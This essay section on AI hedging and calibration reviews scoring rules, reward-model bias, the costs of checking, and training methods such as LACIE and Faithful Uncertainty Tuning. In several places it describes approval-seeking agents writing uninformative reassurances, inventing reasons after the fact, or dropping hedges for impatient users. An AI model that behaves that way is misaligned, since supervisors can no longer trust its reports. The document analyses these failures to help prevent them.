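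### Rewarding doubt without getting it everywhere

One remedy is to give some credit for hedges, but a careless scoring rule would make models hedge everything. Suppose a hedged wrong answer earns 0.2 points instead of zero, and a hedged right answer still earns 1. Hedging then never lowers the score and sometimes raises it, so a model should hedge every answer, and its hedges will carry no information.

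Hedging has to cost something when the answer is right. If a hedged right answer earns 0.8, a model with a chance *p* of being right gains from hedging only when

$$0.8p + 0.2(1 - p) > p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 0.5.$$

Reward models can also learn to favour hedges for poor reasons. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred answers in one training set were longer and more hedged than the rejected ones. Training on this set raised the correlation between a reward model's preferences and the difference in hedge count between two answers from 0.07 to 0.26. The trained model still preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs, possibly because the harmful answers contained more hedges.

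Some developers limit the number of hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, counts words such as "possibly" and "appears" and allows more of them in longer descriptions. Each hedge over the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. The penalty deters a model from hedging everything, but the allowance doesn't depend on how clear the image is.

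Other graders' ratings depend on which part of an answer is hedged. Under the labelling instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an LLM judge assesses whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. An answer with mistakes gets a better rating if it identifies the doubtful part than if it expresses doubt in general. The judge can apply this rule only if it can find the mistakes.

Proper scoring rules deal with the problem more generally. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best average score by stating its true chance of being right. One example gives $1 - (q - y)^2$ points, where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance is *p*, the average score is

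$$1 - p(1 - p) - (q - p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Overstating confidence adds the same penalty as understating it by the same amount.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 97% of the 900 unhedged answers and 70% of the 100 hedged ones were right. A model that stated those two probabilities would average 0.953 points. It would average 0.943 by claiming certainty every time and only 0.75 by always saying 50%, so it no longer gains by hedging everything. But it would average 0.946 by stating its overall accuracy, 94.3%, after every answer. Picking out the doubtful answers adds only 0.007 points to that, so the incentive to do it is weak when most answers are right.

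The rule also requires a number, which a written hedge doesn't give. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a language model to rate a sentence's confidence from 0 to 100 from its wording alone, with human ratings of common phrases as a guide. If that rating doesn't match how readers understand a phrase, training will reward the wrong phrase.

Grading errors can also reward a model for misstating its confidence. If a grader rejects one in ten right answers, a model that is always right gets its best score by stating 90%. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) studies how such errors can lead researchers to choose the wrong method of calibrating a model. It notes that judges without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers, while judges that rely only on references can reject right answers the references leave out. If the judge also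 rejects right answers because they contain hedges, the model is again penalized for expressing doubt, even under a proper scoring rule. Extracting the answer before checking it, and rating the wording separately, would keep the hedge from affecting whether the answer is marked correct.

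## What makes a hedge honest and useful

Rewards can push a model to hedge everything, if hedging never loses points, or to hedge nothing, if people prefer a confident tone. Either way, the model's wording depends on the reward and not on the answer. A hedge is honest if its use depends on the chance that the claim is wrong. If *p* is that chance and *a* is anything that affects how much blame or approval the writer will get, an honest writer satisfies

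$$P(\text{hedge} \mid p, a) = P(\text{hedge} \mid p),$$

and hedges more often as *p* rises. A doctor who writes "low suspicion" in every note for legal protection fails this test. So does a model that drops its hedges when the user seems impatient.

The stakes can still affect what a writer mentions. A doctor may reasonably mention a 2% chance of a blocked artery in the lung and leave out a 2% chance of a harmless rash. But if the doctor mentions either one, the wording should fit 2%, and the recommendation can reflect how serious the condition is.

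### Why hedges are easy to fake

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no effort or expense to send and that the receiver can't verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled a sender who knows something that the receiver needs for a decision. If the two want the same outcome, the sender can reveal everything. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer the messages become, and beyond some point they carry no information. An agent rewarded for approval benefits when its supervisor accepts the work, sound or not, so it has an incentive to write "this should work" either way.

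A signal can stay informative when the sender and receiver have different interests, as long as it is harder to send when it is false. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), education can be evidence of ability because less able workers find it harder to obtain. A scoring rule that takes points off hedged right answers and gives some credit for hedged wrong ones works the same way. Applying the same penalty to every hedge reduces the number of hedges but doesn't by itself move them to the doubtful claims.

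Another remedy is to make the message verifiable. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, separates reports that update a supervisor's understanding from reports meant only to secure approval. An agent might write, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version" (a merge conflict arises when two people have changed the same code). The sentence could be a true account or a way to avoid questions. If the agent adds "because the older one still referenced the removed endpoint", the supervisor can check the older version for that reference.

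Lumbroso proposes that each important choice in delegated work be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. To test such a record, a second reader who has seen nothing else predicts how a particular change to the task would affect the choice. The model that did the work then repeats the task from scratch, with and without the change, and the tester compares the results with the prediction.

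A writer could test a hedge by asking what evidence would justify removing it. Suppose an agent writes, "I'm not sure this works on Windows, because I ran it only on Linux." The agent should remove the hedge if it then sees a successful Windows run, but keep it if it learns only that the supervisor is in a hurry. "There may be some remaining issues" is harder to test because no particular result would justify removing it.

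Lumbroso's cases illustrate such records but don't show that they improve decisions. In one, a draft record for a software tool recommended switching an option off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off since 2022, and the recommendation was withdrawn. The stated reason made the mistake easy to find, but a careful reviewer might have found it anyway. An agent can also invent a plausible condition after making its choice, so the test compares the record with what the model does.

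### Two honest policies with different costs

An honest hedge can still waste a reader's time. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A check takes 5 minutes and catches every error, and an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes. Under policy A, the model hedges 150 outputs, 80 of them wrong. Under policy B, it hedges 600, 95 of them wrong. Both policies hedge a larger share of the wrong outputs than of the right ones.

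| What readers do | Checks | Minutes spent checking | Uncaught errors | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Policy A, check every hedged output | 150 | 750 | 20 | 1,950 |
| Policy B, check every hedged output | 600 | 3,000 | 5 | 3,300 |
| Policy B, check a third of hedged outputs at random | 200 | 1,000 | about 68 | about 5,100 |

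If readers check every hedged output, policy B catches 15 more errors than policy A but requires 450 more checks. Those extra checks take 2,250 minutes and save 900 minutes.

Readers are also less likely to keep up with policy B, because it requires 50 hours of checking and 84% of the outputs they check turn out to be fine. If they skip two-thirds of the checks, their total loss rises to about 5,100 minutes, which is worse than if they ignored the hedges and checked everything. Readers of policy A who skipped the same share of checks would lose about 4,650 minutes.

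Which policy is better depends on how much time an uncaught error wastes. The two policies take the same total time when an uncaught error wastes 150 minutes, because policy B's extra checks take 2,250 minutes and catch 15 more errors, which saves 2,250 minutes. Above 400 minutes per error, checking everything takes the least total time. A hospital and the developer of a trivia app could therefore reasonably want different amounts of hedging from the same model, and each could set its own cut-off if the model supplied a probability.

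### Five conditions for a useful hedge

A hedge can improve an outcome only if it is informative and reaches a person or program that can act on it. The recipient must also notice the hedge, understand it and have a practical way to respond. Each condition has apparent exceptions, which help to state it more precisely.

Hedges that are unrelated to errors give readers no reason to check one answer instead of another, but the randomly placed hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment on medical questions did seem to help a little. The example of the 1,000 outputs suggests why. If the model hedged 150 outputs at random, about 15 of them would be wrong, and readers who checked only those 150 would lose 5,850 minutes in total, 150 minutes fewer than if they checked nothing. The average output has a 10% chance of being wrong, above the 8.3% at which checking starts to save time, so any reminder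 to check would have helped. If only 50 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the same random hedges would increase the total loss from 3,000 minutes to 3,300. An uninformative hedge can therefore help only people who would otherwise check too little.

A hedge needs to be passed on until someone or something resolves the doubt. If a summariser turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", the doctor can't take the uncertainty into account. But if a program finds too little evidence for an answer, then searches again and finds the missing rule, the user doesn't need to hear about the earlier doubt. Instructions to preserve the level of certainty only partly prevent hedges from being lost, and passing on a model's hidden states requires access to its internals.

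Software can respond to uncertainty that people overlook. Programmers dismissed highlights on improbable code as noise, and a user in a hurry may skip "I'm not sure". A program that withholds every answer below a set confidence doesn't rely on anyone noticing a hedge.

Readers don't need to understand a hedge perfectly, but a misreading does harm when it changes what they do. Suppose a model's "likely" answers are right 70% of the time. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 85% still sees a 15% chance of error and will check the answer, as they would if they knew the correct figure. A reader who takes it to mean 95% sees only a 5% chance of error and won't check.

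Software can misread a hedge too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested whether language models translate consistently between phrases and numbers in both directions. Most did, but a few did no better than chance.

Finally, the reader needs a worthwhile way to respond to the hedge. In the exam experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were better at judging the model's accuracy when its hedges matched its confidence, but they couldn't look anything up and their answers didn't improve. A perfect check is worth at most *pL*, the chance of error times the loss. A hedged output under policy A has a 53% chance of being wrong, so checking it is worth up to 32 minutes. Under policy B the chance is 16%, so checking is worth up to 9.5 minutes. Where no check exists, a reader may still be able to wait, choose an easily reversed option, or leave the task undone.

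Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose that 90% of policy A's hedges survive, readers notice 80% of those, understand 90% of the ones they notice, and act on 80% of the ones they understand. They then check only

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 52\%$$

of the hedged outputs. If the losses fall equally on right and wrong outputs, the total cost rises from 1,950 to about 3,900 minutes, although no single stage lost more than a fifth of the hedges.

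### Naming the doubtful claim and the check

"Parts of this biography may be inaccurate" leaves readers to work out which parts and what to do about them. A more useful hedge might be: "He may have been born in San Jose instead of San Francisco, because sources often confuse the two. His Wikipedia page should settle it in about two minutes." With this hedge, readers know which claim is in doubt and why, where to check it, and roughly how long that should take.

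*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool built on this idea. The tool marks doubtful words, sentences and passages in a long answer, as well as statements that seem to conflict, and ranks them by how much they need checking. When a user selects one, a card explains the concern and suggests an action, such as a web search or a follow-up question, with its expected cost. To rank most of the items, the tool uses a small statistical model that estimates the probability that evidence supports each one, and puts the least supported first. The researchers trained the model on 7,059 pieces of AI text that GPT-5.4 had labelled with the help of web searches.

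Eighteen people, aged 18 to 26, each prepared two AI-written texts for a teammate, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. They could make only five checks per text.

| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task, in minutes | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on text without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
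| Correct judgements after a check | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All the differences except the one in correct judgements were statistically significant. U-Lens directed people to the errors, but they didn't always recognise them. With the tool, they misjudged an average of 1.4 of their five checks, and at most 0.13 of those misjudgements could have involved text without an error. On average, each person therefore examined more than one real error without judging it to be wrong.

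The experiment can't separate the effects of the reason, the named check and the ranking, because U-Lens had all three and the simpler display had none. People chose U-Lens's main recommended action for only 43 of their 90 checks. Ten of the 18 people said the guidance helped them decide what to ask or look for, so naming the question may be more useful than naming the tool to use. Eight found the explanations too long or repetitive. Precision alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the shaded words in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* were even more specific but made people agree with wrong answers as well as right ones.

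Marking the doubtful parts can also make people neglect the rest. One participant said that if an error was in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Under policy A, 20 errors are in outputs without a hedge. If readers would have spotted 5 of those in ordinary reading, they lose 300 minutes by skipping the unmarked text. A tool could reduce this risk by prompting readers to check unmarked text occasionally, which would also show how many errors it fails to mark.

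### Putting a number beside the word

Writing "likely (about 70%)" instead of "likely" makes the word much less ambiguous. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) cites earlier studies in which combining words and numbers helped people reason about probability. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) recommends that organisations use precise numbers rather than phrases, because the choice of phrase can sway a decision even when the probability is the same.

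Neither finding shows that the numbers in AI answers improve decisions. A number makes a hedge easier to understand without making it more informative, and the percentages that models generate are often badly calibrated. People can also misread numbers. Some users interviewed by Warren and colleagues thought a percentage was the share of the answer that was accurate. "About 70 of 100 answers like this one are right" would prevent that misreading, but a developer can honestly write it only with a record of how often similar answers were right.

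### Rules for software and referral to a person

Software can follow a rule only if the doubt arrives in a form that the rule can use. The record for a referral letter could have required fields for the chance of being right, the main alternative and the question that would settle the matter:

```json
{
  "clinic": "cardiology",
  "chance_right": 0.45,
  "alternative": "chest clinic",
  "question": "Is the chest pain or the cough the main problem?"
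}
```

The system also needs a rule for each value, including a missing one. Suppose that sending a patient to the wrong clinic costs 60 minutes. An automatic check takes 5 minutes and catches half of the errors, and a nurse who reads the letter takes 20 minutes and catches them all. If *p* is the chance of error, the average costs in minutes are

$$\text{act: } 60p, \qquad \text{check: } 5 + 30p, \qquad \text{refer to the nurse: } 20.$$

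Acting has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 16.7%, checking when it is between 16.7% and 50%, and referral when it is above 50%. The letter above has a 55% chance of error, so it should go to the nurse. If a letter's record doesn't include the chance that it is right, the program should not treat the letter as certain. It could reject the record or use the average error rate for such letters.

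These thresholds work only if the numbers are calibrated. If a model assigns 90% confidence to letters that it gets right 70% of the time, the program will act on all of them without a check. Each letter will then take 18 minutes on average, compared with 14 if it had been checked.

Xia and colleagues list other responses a program can choose, such as retrieving more documents, trying again, revising the answer or declining to give one. They also note that different uses need different qualities in a signal. A list that ranks answers for review needs only the right order, while an automatic rule needs a threshold whose meaning stays the same. A score that puts the riskiest letters first can therefore be good enough for a nurse who reads from the top of the list but unsafe for deciding which letters nobody reads.

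The company-policy assistant in their example also has a component that checks each draft and determines whether a human should review it first. The system logs its confidence in any answer it sends without review.

Lumbroso warns that when a form asks for reasons, an agent trained to win approval will write something that looks like a reason, and that any form becomes "ceremony" if nobody checks its contents. He describes a convention that requires each completion report to name what the agent did not verify. A supervisor can compare that line with the record of what the agent ran, which is harder to do with a general statement of confidence.

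The person who receives a referral may also approve it without much thought. Lumbroso cites Ben Green's argument that human oversight of government algorithms is often a rubber stamp. He also cites an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, although they liked this design less. Similarly, the nurse could read the letter and choose a clinic before seeing the model's choice. Neither Lumbroso nor Xia and colleagues report a controlled test of whether required fields or referral thresholds improve decisions.

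### Training models on what readers conclude

A model has to produce informative hedges before any of these designs can use them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) judges a text by the forecasts that people make after reading it. A model is linguistically calibrated for a group of readers if their forecasts are calibrated. For example, when doctors read its notes and conclude that a patient has a 60% chance of having a condition, about 60% of such patients should have it. This definition applies to long texts with many claims, and it accounts for everything that affects the reader, including tone.

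In the first stage of training, the model writes many versions of a paragraph, and another model merges them into one, basing the confidence of each claim on how often it appeared. If 90% of the versions name the same band as the winner of a prize, the merged paragraph might read "I am 90% confident that it was this band". The first model then learns to write such paragraphs directly. In the second stage, a program that stands in for a reader uses the model's paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the program gave to the right answer.

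This reward is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of having condition A and a 40% chance of having condition B. A note that leads the reader to put the chance of A at 60% earns an average of

$$0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx -0.67,$$

and one that leads the reader to 95% earns about −1.23. A note that sounds too sure therefore loses points even though A is the more likely condition.

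Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, now an old and very small model. Simulated and human readers made better-calibrated forecasts from its text than from text by a version trained only to be factually correct, and their forecasts were about as accurate or more accurate. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions and biographies.

The human readers gave forecasts and didn't make decisions with anything at stake. The researchers also told them to ignore what they already knew, and many of the model's hedges were percentages, which are easy to turn into a forecast. A less patient reader might struggle with the style, because hedges can be frequent. In a sample biography of a racing car designer, six of the seven sentences include a statement of confidence.

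Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) come closer to testing decisions in *LACIE*, where they trained a model with a simulated listener that accepts or rejects each answer. The listener sees the response with the answer itself hidden, so it has to judge from the wording. Training favours responses that lead the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and it treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one.

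Five people then accepted or rejected answers to trivia questions that they couldn't answer themselves:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
| Good decisions overall | 52% | 69% |

People accepted far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, which is what a useful hedge should achieve. Some of the gain may come from the model declining to answer, since the share of questions it didn't answer rose from 0.8% to 25% in a separate automatic test. The model also learned to sound surer when it was right. For example, it gave the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh." and "100%" confidence when it correctly named the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

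### Training models on their internal confidence

The methods that train on readers' conclusions need questions with known answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which needs only the model and a set of questions. The model answers each question ten times. For each answer, a program measures the share of the other answers that don't contradict it, then adds a phrase from a fixed scale. Agreement between 40% and 55% becomes "possible", between 55% and 70% becomes "likely", and above 90% becomes "certain". The model trains on the hedged answers until it can write them without repeated sampling.

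Researchers score how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models score about 0.5 or less by default, and that asking them to express doubt adds at most 0.2. On questions about lesser-known people and works, the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo2 scored 0.52 by default, 0.58 when it was asked to hedge, and 0.78 after training. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

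This training makes hedges reflect the model's confidence more faithfully, but the model can still be wrong when its confidence is high. If it gives the same false answer ten times, the training teaches it to call that answer certain. That wording doesn't come from an attempt to please the reader or avoid blame, but it doesn't warn the reader of the mistake.

A hedge can also mislead readers even when it matches the model's confidence. More than half of the trained model's answers on those questions used "impossible" or "almost impossible", the phrases for agreement of 20% or less. One answer was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The phrase reflected the model's low confidence in its own guess, but a reader would probably take the sentence as a firm denial. "I don't know who directed it" would be clearer. Eikema and colleagues didn't test the hedges on readers,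 and their score can't detect this problem because it measures only how well the phrase matches the model's confidence, not how useful the answer is.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* changes the answer after the model has written it, so the model needs no new training. The method starts with a measure of confidence, such as the agreement among 20 answers, and corrects it using a set of questions with known answers. If answers scored at 90% were right only about 65% of the time, it lowers 90% to about 65%. It then looks up hedges that readers are likely to interpret as about 65%, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer. The method also tries to match how much readers disagree about a phrase, so it distinguishes a phrase that everyone reads as 65% from one that people read as anything from 40% to 90%.

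On questions similar to those used for the correction, the method reduced the average calibration error of the wording by up to 58% and did better than asking the model to hedge. Agreement among repeated answers was the best starting measure, but it takes a lot of computation because the model has to answer many times. The test used three small language models in place of human readers, so it doesn't show that people would understand the new wording or act on it.

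Of these four training and rewriting methods, only *LACIE* has been tested on whether people accept or reject answers, and participants in that test could not check doubtful ones. An experiment could let participants spend time checking answers, penalize them for each error they miss, and give each group answers from a different method. The researchers could then compare the groups' total losses from time and penalties, as with policies A and B, to see whether a better match between words and confidence reduces those losses.
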